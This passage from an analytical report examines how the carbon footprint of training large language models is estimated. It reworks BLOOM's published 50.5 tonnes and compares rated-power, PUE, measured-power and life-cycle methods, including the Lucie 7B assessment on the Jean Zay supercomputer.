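Electricity accounts for the remaining 39.3 of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes of CO2e. Luccioni and colleagues estimated the GPUs' electricity use from their rated power, then added the electricity they measured the cluster drawing when it was running nothing. Few earlier accounts had included this idle electricity. But the two parts overlap, and the team's own measurements point to a total nearer 43 tonnes.

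### Estimating from rated power

The usual shortcut multiplies GPU-hours by thermal design power (TDP), the maximum sustained power for which the manufacturer rates a chip. For BLOOM this gives

*1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh.*

At 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the study's figure for French electricity, the result is 24.69 tonnes. The team could not record the GPUs' power draw throughout the run, so they used the GPUs' rated power instead. This is a reasonable substitute because they noted that GPU utilisation was close to 100%, though a busy GPU does not always draw its full rated power.

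The shortcut is popular because it needs only the number of GPU-hours and the type of chip. *CroissantLLM* (2024), the paper on a French-English model also trained on Jean Zay, uses it to estimate emissions of 2.80 tonnes for 123,000 GPU-hours. People who repeat such results often leave out what they cover. GENCI, the agency that owns Jean Zay, presents 433 MWh as BLOOM's total energy consumption and 25 tonnes as its carbon footprint, although neither figure includes cooling or any part of the servers except the GPUs.

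Luccioni and colleagues describe TDP as an upper bound. That is true of the chip, but a server contains much more than its GPUs. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, combined measurements from an eight-GPU server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States with benchmark data from a cloud company that uses similar machines. Their results show how far apart the possible inputs are:

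| Eight-GPU H100 server | Power, kW |
|---|---|
| Switched on, no job | 1.8 |
| Rating of the eight GPUs alone (8 × 700 W) | 5.6 |
| Average during the most demanding training job | 7.8 |
| Stress test of GPUs and CPUs together | 8.4 |
| Manufacturer's rating for the whole server | 10.2 |

For the most demanding job, the GPU rating gives a figure that is 28% too low, and the server rating gives one that is 31% too high. Readers of a carbon account therefore need to know which rating "TDP" refers to.

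The error also depends on the job. One image model, trained in small batches, drew only 4.6 kW on average, probably because the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula that takes the workload into account:

*average server power = idle power + β × log(x) ÷ (α + log(x))*

Here x is the number of calculations each server performs in one training step, β sets how much power computing can add, and α sets how quickly power approaches its maximum. A version with separate β values for language and image models had an average error of 11.4% against measured power, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on power ratings. The fitted values are for H100 servers, so they can't be applied to BLOOM's A100s.

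Rated power gives the least accurate estimate of electricity use for a whole fleet of machines with mixed uses. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. The GPUs used 74,491 kWh, only 41.6% of what they would have used at their rated power. Rated power is a better guide for a large training run, which keeps its chips much busier.

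Average system power per chip is a better input than TDP when the operator has published it. *LLMCarbon* (2023), which presents a model for predicting the footprints of language models, uses such values. They cover the accelerator, its share of the host processor and memory, and the network interface. The value for GPT-3 is 330 watts per GPU.

### The measurements on Jean Zay

To find out how much electricity the Jean Zay cluster used beyond the computing itself, Luccioni and colleagues measured the power draw of its A100 GPU partition in three states. Subtracting each reading from the next gives the power that each state adds to the previous one.

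| State of the partition | Total, kW | Added by this step, kW | Share of full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers off; network, storage and cooling on (infrastructure consumption) | 27 | 27 | 13.5% |
| Servers on, running no jobs (idle consumption) | 91 | 64 | 32% |
| Servers training BLOOM (dynamic consumption) | 200 | 109 | 54.5% |

Infrastructure and idle consumption add up to a static consumption of 91 kW. For every kilowatt-hour the training code added, the partition used another 0.83 kWh that it would have used with its servers on but idle.

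The idle figure of 64 kW is plausible. It works out to 1.3 kW for each of BLOOM's 48 servers, somewhat less than the 1.8 kW that Newkirk and colleagues report for a newer and more powerful machine. GPUs probably account for less than half of it. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that an idle H100 draws 72.5 watts in tests on the US supercomputer Kestrel. If BLOOM's A100s drew the same, all 384 would have used about 28 kW, leaving 36 kW for the CPUs, memory, fans and power supplies. This is a good reason to measure whole servers. The BLOOM study left the CPUs out of its dynamic estimate because they use little energy, but that may not be true of the servers' other components.

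Static consumption can take an even larger share on a lightly loaded machine. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports wattmeter measurements of a server that drew about 745 watts with no job running. Over the same length of time, the idle server used 84% as much electricity as it did during one training experiment and 73% as much as during another. Most of the electricity in these experiments therefore did not depend on the code. Both experiments were short, the longer one taking about 16 minutes, so they are a poor guide to a run on hundreds of GPUs.

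"Idle" in the Jean Zay experiment means that no program was running. Lei and colleagues use "execution-idle" for a GPU that has a program loaded but is waiting for data. In their example, an Nvidia L40S drew about 110 watts while it waited and about 35 watts once the program had ended, probably because its clock speed stays high during the wait so that work can resume quickly. Training jobs in their cluster were execution-idle for 13% of their running time, which accounted for 6% of their energy. On Jean Zay, the extra power drawn by waiting GPUs would be included in the 109 kW of dynamic consumption, which covers all the electricity added by running the job.

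The study applies the static power to the whole run:

*91 kW × 2,820 hours = 256,646 kWh, or 14.6 tonnes of CO2e.*

The 2,820 hours are the run's GPU-hours divided by 384 GPUs.

### What PUE adds, and what it cannot add

Most estimates that count more than the chips' electricity multiply it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, power conversion and other overheads use 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses.

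PUE is a measure of the building that treats working and idle servers alike. A data centre with 100 kW of idle servers and 20 kW of cooling has a PUE of 1.2 even though it computes nothing. The line between computing and overhead can also be arbitrary. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied contain 12 fan modules, and a meter at the server counts the fans' electricity as computing. If the same fans were mounted in the room, their electricity would count as overhead and raise the PUE.

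Luccioni and colleagues decided to measure because, they argued, PUE leaves out key aspects of idle consumption. PUE's numerator includes all the electricity the facility uses, so the omission comes from multiplying PUE by an incomplete figure. Multiplying it by the GPUs' electricity alone adds a proportional amount for cooling but leaves out the host processors, memory and fans, which are classed as computing equipment rather than overhead. Multiplying it by the metered electricity of complete servers, network and storage would give the right total, including idle power.

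For comparison with other models, the BLOOM study also multiplies the 24.69 tonnes by a PUE of 1.2, which gives about 30. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models, assumes a PUE of 1.1 for every model it compares and gets 27 tonnes for BLOOM. The measured 200 kW over 2,820 hours corresponds to 32 tonnes, so the estimate with the higher PUE comes within 8% of it. This is partly luck, because two errors offset each other to some extent. The calculation omits the electricity used by the rest of the servers, but it also assumes that the GPUs drew their rated power, when they probably drew less.

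PUE can also be misreported when a facility reuses its heat. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023), on French speech models, gives Jean Zay a PUE of 0.65 "including heat transfer to nearby infrastructures". PUE can't be lower than 1, since a facility can't use less electricity than the equipment inside it. Using 0.65 instead of 1.2 lowers the reported electricity by 46% without changing how much the supercomputer uses. Operators have a separate measure for reused heat, energy reuse effectiveness, which can fall below 1. For Jean Zay's newer H100 partition, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* reports a PUE of 1.21 and an energy reuse effectiveness of 0.93.

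### An overlap in the 50.5 tonnes

The published total has three entries:

*11.2 embodied + 24.69 dynamic + 14.6 static = 50.5 tonnes of CO2e*

The second and third entries come from different methods. The dynamic entry uses the GPUs' rated power of 400 watts each, or 153.6 kW for 384 GPUs. The static entry uses the measured 91 kW. Together they imply an average of 244.6 kW, but the team measured 200 kW for the whole system during training. The mismatch is visible within the article, where dynamic consumption is 54.5% of the power in the experiment but 63% of the electricity emissions in the final table.

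Part of the excess comes from counting the GPUs' idle power twice. A GPU's rating covers all the power it draws, including its idle power, and the 64 kW for idle servers includes that idle power again. At 72.5 watts per GPU, the Kestrel figure, the double count would be about 28 kW of the 44.6 kW excess. The other 17 kW or so would mean that the GPUs ran below their rating, at no more than about 356 watts on average. These estimates are rough because the Kestrel figure is for H100s, and BLOOM's A100s may draw more or less when idle.

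Using the measured power throughout removes the overlap:

*200 kW × 2,820 hours = 564,057 kWh, or 32.2 tonnes of CO2e*

| | Published, tonnes | Share | From measured power, tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied | 11.2 | 22% | 11.2 | 26% |
| Dynamic | 24.7 | 49% | 17.5 | 40% |
| Static | 14.6 | 29% | 14.6 | 34% |
| Total | 50.5 | 100% | 43.4 | 100% |

The correction lowers the total by 7 tonnes, or 14%. It also strengthens the study's main finding, because the electricity added by running the training code is 40% of the corrected footprint. Counting only that electricity therefore misses a larger share of the footprint than the study reported.

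The lower total is reliable only to the extent that the 200 kW reading covered everything the run used. One check is to compare it with later data from the same computing centre, IDRIS, which monitored the electricity use of its H100 partition for 273 days in 2025. Scaled up to a year and including storage, cooling and power losses, that use came to 10,299 MWh for 11.39 million GPU-hours. This is 0.90 kWh per GPU-hour, or 1.29 times the H100's rating of 700 watts. BLOOM's 200 kW works out to 0.52 kWh per GPU-hour, or 1.30 times the A100's rating, while the published total implies 1.59 times. The close match between the first two ratios supports the measured figure over the published total, though the H100 partition serves many projects with lighter jobs and has more efficient liquid cooling.

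In the most demanding training job at Brookhaven, however, the server drew 1.39 times the combined rating of its GPUs, excluding room cooling. On Jean Zay, idle and dynamic consumption together were only 1.13 times the rating. If BLOOM's servers had behaved like the one at Brookhaven, they would have drawn 214 kW and the partition about 241 kW. The average of 245 kW implied by the published total is therefore physically possible. But the team measured a lower figure during BLOOM's own run, and that reading should count for more than a comparison with different servers.

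It is also unclear which machines the reading covered, because the article refers to the partition without giving a number of servers. BigScience announced the training on Jean Zay's 416 A100 GPUs, which would fill 52 servers, the 48 in use plus four spares. If the reading included all 52, excluding the spares' share of static power would lower BLOOM's emissions by about 1.1 tonnes. There is a good case for including it, since the project kept those servers ready for failures.

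Storage is harder to assign because BLOOM shared it with other users of Jean Zay, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Some of the 27 kW may have powered storage for those users, or the reading may have missed storage that BLOOM used elsewhere in the machine. It would be more serious if the reading covered fewer than 48 servers, because the true power would then be higher, but the article gives 200 kW for the whole system during BLOOM's training.

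The study's code and data are in BigScience's *carbon-footprint* (2021), a public repository that the project set up for logs from CodeCarbon. This program estimates the electricity used by a computer's GPUs, CPUs and memory while code runs, so its logs can't show how much the network or cooling used. As of April 2025, the repository had not changed since 3 November 2022, the day the preprint appeared, although the team revised the article for the journal in May 2023. Only a record of which meters the team read, and which servers those meters covered, would settle the matter.

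### Where the 81 tonnes may come from

Of the 81 tonnes that Le Scao and colleagues report, 11 come from manufacturing, 25 from the energy used in training and 45 from idle consumption. They don't explain how they arrived at the idle figure.

The 45 tonnes can't come from the idle consumption measured on Jean Zay. At 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, they correspond to about 790,000 kWh, or an average of 280 kW over the run. That is three times the measured static power and more than the whole partition drew during training.

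A likely explanation lies in the ratio of total to dynamic power, 200 ÷ 109 = 1.835. Multiplying the 24.69 tonnes by this ratio gives 45.3 tonnes, which would be an estimate of all the electricity, dynamic and static together. If someone then entered that figure as idle consumption alone, the sum would count dynamic consumption twice:

*11.2 + 24.7 + 45.3 = 81.2 tonnes*

This matches the published total and all three of its parts, but it remains an inference, since neither paper confirms it.

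Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2024) recommend the same ratio as a replacement for PUE in *Integrating carbon footprint information in research papers*, a set of slides on tools for carbon accounting. They call PUE "incomplete" and instead multiply a job's electricity by 1.834, citing the Jean Zay tests. Ligozat also co-wrote the BLOOM study. The ratio is correct only if the starting figure is the power that a job adds to an idle server. The tools in the slides start from either the GPU's rating or its own power sensor, and both already include idle power. For a calculation based on ratings, a multiplier of 1.30 (200 ÷ 153.6) reproduces the Jean Zay measurement. The slides' estimate for BLOOM is 59 tonnes, which is higher than the study's figure partly because it assigns 330 kg to the manufacture of each GPU instead of 150 kg.

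The next table puts the routes side by side. All use 57 grams per kilowatt-hour and the same 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing.

| Method | Average power, kW | Electricity, MWh | Emissions from electricity, tonnes | With manufacturing, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours × TDP | 154 | 433 | 24.7 | 35.9 |
| The same × PUE of 1.1 | 169 | 477 | 27.2 | 38.4 |
| The same × PUE of 1.2 | 184 | 520 | 29.6 | 40.8 |
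| Measured total power | 200 | 564 | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| TDP plus measured static power (BLOOM study) | 245 | 690 | 39.3 | 50.5 |
| TDP × 1.835 | 282 | 795 | 45.3 | 56.5 |
| Le Scao and colleagues | 435 | 1,228 | 70 | 81 |

The estimates of the electricity used by a single training run on known hardware differ by almost a factor of three. None of this difference comes from uncertainty about the grid or the length of the run.

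### What to meter, and errors to look for

For a new training run, the most useful reading is the total electricity that enters the servers, network and storage from start to finish. This includes idle power, host processors and fans, so multiplying it by the operator's PUE adds cooling and power losses without omitting or double-counting any electricity. Readings with the servers off and with them idle are not needed for the total, but they show how much electricity an operator could save by switching off unused machines.

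Cumulative readings are safer than spot checks because power use fluctuates during language-model training. In one benchmark in Newkirk and colleagues' data, 64 servers adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 kW each and peaked at 8.8 kW. Multiplying the peak by the duration would overstate the electricity used by almost half. Where there is no cumulative meter, the operator can sample power frequently with very little computing overhead. The program Lei and colleagues used to record GPU power every second took less than 0.05% of the servers' CPU capacity. GPU sensors don't measure the rest of the server, so the operator should also read a meter at the server's power inlet while the job runs, and use the ratio of the two readings to scale the GPU figure up to the whole server.

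On a shared cluster, a project's electricity figure also depends on whether it includes a share of the idle hours between jobs. Dividing the H100 partition's electricity by the 11.39 million GPU-hours that projects used gives 0.90 kWh per GPU-hour and assigns all of the electricity to those projects. Dividing by the 12.75 million GPU-hours available would give 0.81 kWh and leave some of the electricity unassigned. The BLOOM study treats idle time inconsistently. Its manufacturing figure includes a share for the 15% of the time when Jean Zay's machines are not in use, but its electricity figure covers only the hours of the run. If the servers stay on at 91 kW between jobs, including the same share of idle time in the electricity figure would add about 2.6 tonnes and bring the corrected total to 46 tonnes.

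A reader can first check a published account by dividing the reported electricity by GPU-hours × TDP. A ratio of exactly 1 means the account covers only the GPUs, at their rated power. A ratio between 1.1 and 1.2 probably means it adds PUE but nothing for the rest of the server. The two Jean Zay partitions come out at about 1.3, and heavily loaded servers like the one at Brookhaven would reach about 1.7 in a building with a PUE of 1.2. The 81-tonne version of BLOOM's footprint has a ratio of 2.8, high enough that a reader should look for something counted twice. The 50.5-tonne version also contains an overlap, but its ratio of 1.6 is plausible, so finding the overlap requires checking whether the parts add up to the total power the team measured.

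In their slides, Morand and colleagues warn against other, more basic errors: entering the wrong processor or power rating, treating one CPU core as if it drew as much power as a GPU, and counting electricity used by another program on the same machine. The last error is easy to miss when a job uses only some of a server's GPUs, because a meter at the power inlet records the whole server's electricity use. Anyone reporting the result should divide the reading between jobs by a rule, such as each job's share of the GPU-hours, and state that rule next to the result.

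## Counting cooling, power, storage and building construction

The 11.2 tonnes of embodied emissions in BLOOM's footprint cover only servers and GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues left out the emissions from making the disks that held the data and the equipment that powered and cooled the machines, and from constructing the building. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* gives figures for most of these items on a newer part of the same supercomputer. Making the storage, power and cooling equipment there caused almost twice the emissions of making the servers and GPUs.

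### The assessment of Lucie 7B

The French consortium OpenLLM-France trained Lucie 7B, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, for about three months on Jean Zay's H100 partition. The partition dates from 2024 and has 364 servers with four GPUs each. Marc Léobet, Pierre-François Lavallée and Jean-Pierre Lorré estimated the footprint of the whole partition for one year and then assigned Lucie a share in proportion to its GPU-hours. Lavallée works at IDRIS, so the team had the site's own electricity data.

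For each server, they counted 1,400 kg of CO2e for the host computer and 164 kg for each GPU, which is Nvidia's figure for the H100. For storage, they took values from a 2020 study of Jean Zay and scaled them up to today's capacity. They reused the 2020 values unchanged for the cooling equipment, backup power supplies and power distribution equipment, because these are still the same.

| Jean Zay's H100 partition | Manufacturing, tonnes | Lifetime, years | Tonnes a year | Grams per GPU-hour |
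|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and GPUs | 748 | 10 | 74.8 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| Power chain | 268 | 25 | 10.7 | 0.9 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 | 2.7 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| All of the above | 2,169 | – | 194.2 | 17.1 |
| Electricity | – | – | 223.5 | 19.6 |
| Total | – | – | 417.7 | 36.7 |

Spreading manufacturing emissions over each component's lifetime changes how the components rank. The cooling system accounts for 28% of the manufacturing total but only 16% of the 194.2 tonnes a year, because its emissions are spread over 20 years.

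The electricity entry is 10,299 MWh at 21.7 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the French average for 2024. Dividing the annual total by the 11.39 million GPU-hours that projects used gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Lucie's training took 574,564 GPU-hours, so its footprint is 21.1 tonnes of CO2e.

Léobet and colleagues attribute 46% of emissions to manufacturing and 54% to operation. Their manufacturing share includes 18 tonnes from leaking refrigerant and diesel for the emergency generators, which are emissions from running the site. Counting them under operation makes the split 42% to 58%. The assessment lists 15 tonnes for the refrigerant, but a leak of 14 kg a year, at 1,430 kg of CO2e per kilogram, comes to 20 tonnes. The difference adds less than half a gram per GPU-hour.

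Storage emissions are surprisingly high. Solid-state drives account for 16% of the partition's storage capacity but 79% of its storage emissions, because they consist largely of memory chips. Scaling 2020 values by capacity probably overstates the drives' emissions, since newer drives fit more data on each chip. Estimates for storage in ordinary data centres are much lower relative to servers. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) gives 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes for the servers in a typical 10 MW facility, 200 to 1,500 tonnes for its storage arrays and 100 to 500 tonnes for its network switches. Even the highest storage value is only a quarter of the lowest server value, whereas on Jean Zay the storage figure is 72% of the figure for servers and GPUs. Supercomputers do need a lot of fast storage, but Jean Zay's storage figure is the first one to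 check if someone repeats the assessment.

### How firm the 21.1 tonnes are

IDRIS uses its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work. Léobet and colleagues assume six years of intensive use and four of lighter work, and the total of ten years is long for computing equipment. Dividing the manufacturing emissions evenly by year assigns 40% of them to the last four years, when the machines do much less work, although later users should carry some share. The BLOOM study assumed a life of six years for servers from the same centre. With six years, the partition's servers and GPUs account for 124.7 tonnes a year instead of 74.8, and embodied emissions rise from 17.1 to 21.4 grams per GPU-hour.

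The second doubtful figure is the PUE of 1.21 for the H100 partition. Over a year, all of Jean Zay uses 15,127 MWh for computing, 935 MWh for storage and 5,803 MWh for cooling and power conditioning, which gives a PUE of 1.36. The H100 partition accounts for 53% of the computing and storage electricity but is assigned only 31% of the electricity for cooling and power conditioning, which implies a PUE of about 1.53 for the rest of the machine.

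That could be correct, because water at 30 °C cools the H100 servers directly, which takes less electricity than chilling air. However, Léobet and colleagues call the partition's overhead its "proportional share" without explaining the proportion, so a reader cannot tell whether it was metered or assumed.

| Assumption changed | Grams per GPU-hour | Lucie 7B, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 21.1 |
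| Servers and GPUs last six years | 41.1 | 23.6 |
| PUE of 1.36 | 39.1 | 22.5 |
| Both | 43.5 | 25.0 |

The result could instead be too high, because the H100s may share the power and cooling equipment with the older partitions. That equipment was already there in 2020, four years before the H100s. The assessment does not give the H100s' share of the 880 tonnes. Assigning them only 53%, in line with their electricity use, would lower the result by 1.7 grams per GPU-hour.

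The totals exclude network equipment and the data centre building. Excluding the building is reasonable because it is old and its construction emissions date from earlier decades, but this makes the result a poor guide to the footprint of a model trained in a new data centre.

### Embodied emissions per GPU-hour

For comparison, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, assessed Kuma, a cluster with similar chips at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. They counted 80 servers with four H100s each, administration servers, network, storage, spare parts, transport and disposal. Using emission factors from Resilio, a commercial database, they estimated embodied emissions at 387.2 tonnes. This is 23.0 grams per GPU-hour when spread over every hour of six years.

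| Account | Grams per GPU-hour | What it covers | Life and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 10.4 | Servers and GPUs | 6 years, 85% |
| Lucie 7B | 17.1 | Servers, GPUs, storage, power chain, cooling, refrigerant and diesel | 10 years for servers and GPUs, 89% |
| Lucie 7B, adjusted | 21.4 | The same | 6 years for servers and GPUs, 89% |
| Kuma | 23.0 | Servers, GPUs, network, storage and spares, with transport and disposal | 6 years, 100% |

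Most of the difference between BLOOM and Lucie comes from what each account includes. With a six-year life, Lucie's servers and GPUs alone come to 10.9 grams per GPU-hour, almost the same as BLOOM's 10.4. Lucie's other 10.5 grams come from items the BLOOM study left out.

Kuma's figure would be even higher if calculated like Lucie's, because it assumes constant use. At Jean Zay's use rate of 89%, it would be 25.8 grams per GPU-hour, before adding any cooling or power equipment. Kuma's manufacturing emissions are 1,210 kg per GPU, compared with 885 kg for servers, GPUs and storage on Jean Zay. Network equipment and spares explain part of that gap, and the two teams' different databases probably explain some of the rest. A sensible provisional range for an H100 and its supporting equipment, excluding the building, is therefore 20 to 30 grams per GPU-hour.

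In the Kuma study, counting embodied emissions affected which GPU power limit was best. Richart and colleagues ran a standard benchmark at various limits. At 450 watts instead of the full 700, the cluster was 11% slower but used about 20% less electricity for the whole calculation, the least of any setting. However, a slower machine is occupied for longer, so each calculation carries more of the embodied emissions. With these included, the best limit was 500 watts on Swiss electricity at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounted for most of the emissions, and the best limit moved back towards 450 watts. Kuma's manufacturing emissions have already occurred, so the higher limit saves carbon only if slower GPUs would lead EPFL to buy more of them.

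The Lucie data can be used to estimate the emissions missing from BLOOM's account, since BLOOM ran on the same site with the same power and cooling equipment. Assigning BLOOM a share of that equipment's embodied emissions, in proportion to its servers' electricity use, adds about 2.4 tonnes. Including storage at Lucie's rate per GPU-hour adds about 5.7 tonnes, though this figure is little more than a guess because Jean Zay's storage has grown since 2022. Together they would raise BLOOM's embodied emissions from 11.2 to about 19 tonnes. The overlap in the electricity figures makes the published total of 50.5 tonnes about 7 tonnes too high, and the missing equipment makes it about 8 tonnes too low, so the two errors nearly cancel.

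### Concrete, steel and the building

Few studies of AI include construction, and those that do report small shares. The most detailed figures are in Google's assessment of its TPUs, where Schneider and colleagues assign each chip 59 to 218 kg for data centre construction, or 15% to 20% of its embodied emissions. Construction is 1.7% of the chip's total emissions over six years if electricity counts at the average carbon intensity of the grids where Google operates, and about 4% if Google's purchases of carbon-free power count as a reduction.

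In all five chip generations, construction emissions come to about 67 kg a year for each kilowatt the machines draw. This suggests that Google divides a building's emissions among machines according to their power, which makes sense because power and cooling capacity usually limit how many machines a data centre can hold. Other assessors can use this rate when they have no data on their own building.

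Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede use a higher rate. For a 1 MW data centre, they assume 1,829 tonnes at construction, rising to 2,400 tonnes over 20 years with maintenance and replacement parts. This is 120 kg per kilowatt a year, including power and cooling equipment. If this rate replaced the 41 tonnes a year for the H100 partition's existing power and cooling equipment, it would add about 9 grams per GPU-hour, or 5 tonnes for Lucie. For BLOOM, the two rates give 4 to 8 tonnes for the facility, which partly overlaps with the estimate above because both include power and cooling equipment.

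An assessor who knows the building's floor area can use it to estimate construction emissions instead. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites a study of a theoretical data centre that used 439 kg of CO2e per square metre for the structure and outer walls. At that rate, a building of 10,000 square metres would come to 4,390 tonnes, excluding equipment such as generators and chillers. In the same study, more efficient cooling could reduce the size of the building by over 16%. The review also reports that construction made up less than 1% of the greenhouse gas emissions in the French company Mistral's assessment of its Large 2 model.

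In Microsoft's *Using Life Cycle Assessment to Drive Innovation for Sustainable Cool Clouds*, Alissa, Nick and colleagues (2025) modelled software, chips, servers, data centre buildings and the grid together. They compared several ways of removing heat, including cold plates, which carry liquid across the chips, and immersion, which submerges whole servers in a fluid. The advanced methods lowered greenhouse gas emissions by 15% to 21% and energy demand by 15% to 20%. Since the two ranges are close, most of the reduction in emissions probably comes from saving energy, and less from changes in materials or construction. Richart and colleagues cite this work as a reason for leaving out Kuma's building and cooling equipment.

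That reason is weaker in Switzerland or France than in most places. A kilowatt drawn all year causes about 3,500 kg of CO2e at Google's average grid intensity, including cooling, so the building's 67 kg is about 2% of that. At the French grid intensity and PUE in the Lucie assessment, the same kilowatt causes 230 kg, and the building's 67 kg would equal 29% of that. The building's share in one country is therefore a poor estimate of its share in another. Emissions per kilowatt of capacity are safer to apply elsewhere, although they also depend on the building's design and materials.

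*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, from the industry group iMasons Climate Accord, that embodied carbon makes up 38% to 69% of a facility's total over 60 years. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede use 20 years, so the iMasons estimate allows for more equipment replacement and more decades of cleaner electricity. It may also define the facility's carbon differently, so it does not directly contradict Google's 1.7%.

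Accounts would be easier to compare if they reported buildings on a separate line. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies, treats whether to count accelerator hardware and whether to count data centre construction as separate decisions. Separate reporting also helps operators, because they can buy cleaner electricity at any time but have to choose building materials before construction. In *The Data Center Surge Has a Hidden Source of Carbon Emissions* (Raimonde, 2026), a manager at the energy research group RMI said that large technology companies had identified concrete as a key driver of their emissions.

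### Embodied emissions in a growing industry

The choice of what to count matters even more for the industry as a whole than for a single model. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects estimates of global data centre emissions around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes of CO2, depending on what each source includes, and in particular on whether it counts embodied emissions.

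According to *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, an analysis by the German insurer Allianz, purchased electricity accounts for more than 70% of AI's carbon footprint today. If power generation decarbonises quickly, that share falls to about half by 2030, and the share of embodied emissions from servers, chips and infrastructure rises to nearly half. This projection assumes that data centres benefit from the cleaner grid, but some now bypass it by generating electricity from gas on site (*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, 2026).

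The rate of data centre expansion determines how much equipment manufacturers have to make. In *Modelling Scenarios for Carbon-aware Geographic Load Shifting of Compute Workloads*, Vanderbauwhede (2025) starts from 55 GW of data centre demand in 2023 and applies growth of 22% a year, the middle of a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey. Demand grows twentyfold to 1,100 GW, and data centres use 9,640 TWh a year, nearly a third of the electricity the world produces now. Vanderbauwhede dates this figure to 2030 in one place, but it fits the paper's horizon of 2040 much better, because growth of 22% a year would bring demand to only about 220 GW by 2030.

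For embodied emissions, Vanderbauwhede contrasts a recent estimate of 5,000 tonnes per megawatt with an older one of 180 to 200 tonnes per megawatt a year. Spread over 20 years, the recent estimate is 250 tonnes per megawatt a year, only somewhat higher than the older one. Building the additional 1,045 GW at 5,000 tonnes per megawatt would emit 5.2 billion tonnes. Jean Zay's H100 partition comes to about 1,800 tonnes per megawatt, counting its storage, power and cooling equipment but not the building. At that rate, the same additional capacity would emit 1.9 billion tonnes.

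The growth rate has a similarly large effect. McKinsey's projections range from 19% to 27% a year and extend only to 2030. Over 15 years, the low end would multiply capacity by 14 and the high end by 36. Extending any of these rates to 2040 is a bold assumption, and Vanderbauwhede says that exponential economic bubbles rarely last more than a decade.

The 5.2 billion tonnes may not fully include emissions from replacing old machines. If capacity grows by 22% a year and equipment lasts six years, about 26% of the equipment in place is less than a year old, with 18% added for growth and 8% replacing retired machines. The share is 40% if equipment lasts three years, and 17% if it lasts six years and capacity does not grow. With 22% annual growth, manufacturers would have to cut manufacturing emissions per unit of capacity by 18% every year to keep the annual total level. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede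 assume in their model that the emissions from making a server fall by 5% over 20 years, but they found no data on how these emissions are actually changing.

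## Converting electricity into emissions

Luccioni and colleagues converted electricity into emissions using a carbon intensity of 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for BLOOM's training run in France and 394 grams for the Google data centre in the United States where they later served the model to users. This sevenfold difference is far larger than the disagreement over how much electricity BLOOM used. A single grid can also have several correct carbon intensities, because assessors define the term in different ways.

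### What a carbon intensity figure covers

A direct figure counts only the gases that power stations release while generating electricity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes direct figures for American power plants in its eGRID database. According to the EPA's *eGRID2023 Technical Guide* (2025), these figures leave out the emissions from extracting, processing and transporting fuel and from building the plants. Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power therefore count as zero. A life cycle figure includes these upstream emissions.

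Including upstream emissions makes the largest relative difference on a clean grid, where they can be a big part of a small total. An account is also inconsistent if it includes the emissions from making servers but uses a direct figure for electricity, which leaves out the emissions from building power stations. Luccioni and colleagues took their 57 grams from a 2020 publication on the outlook for French electricity and don't state whether it includes upstream emissions. Some of the drop from 57 grams to the Lucie assessment's 21.7 may therefore come from different definitions and not from cleaner power.

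EPA's rates apply at the power plant, before losses in the wires. If 5% of the electricity is lost, a data centre that uses 690 MWh needs 726 MWh of generation, and its emissions rise in proportion. The rates also exclude electricity that a region imports from its neighbours, which can matter a lot for a small region.

Another choice is between average and marginal intensity. The average is a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. The marginal intensity is the change in emissions when demand rises or falls by one kilowatt-hour, and it depends on which power stations respond. Nuclear plants and wind farms usually run as much as they can, so gas or coal plants often meet the extra demand. If gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, some of them perhaps outside France, had supplied all the electricity for BLOOM's training, that electricity would have caused 276 tonnes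 of emissions, seven times the 39 tonnes in the published account.

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, use average emissions in their own accounting but recommend methods based on marginal emissions for deciding when or where to operate a new data centre. Averages suit accounting because all users' shares add up to the grid's total. They are a poor guide to decisions because a user's share of existing emissions can differ from the emissions their choice causes. Marginal figures based on the plants that respond in the first year may also be a poor guide to the long-run effect, because a data centre that runs for decades influences which power stations get built.

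Most accounts use the grid's annual average carbon intensity. An hourly account multiplies each hour's electricity by that hour's intensity and adds up the results. Suppose a data centre uses 60 kWh in an hour when the grid emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour and 40 kWh in an hour when it emits 300. Its emissions are 42 kg, while the simple average of 400 grams gives 40 kg. For a training run with steady power use, the time of day hardly matters, since the run covers every hour equally. The season can matter more, because a run of about four months may coincide with unusually clean or dirty months. Guidi and colleagues point out that cooling needs more electricity on hot days, which could push emissions above or below the annual estimate.

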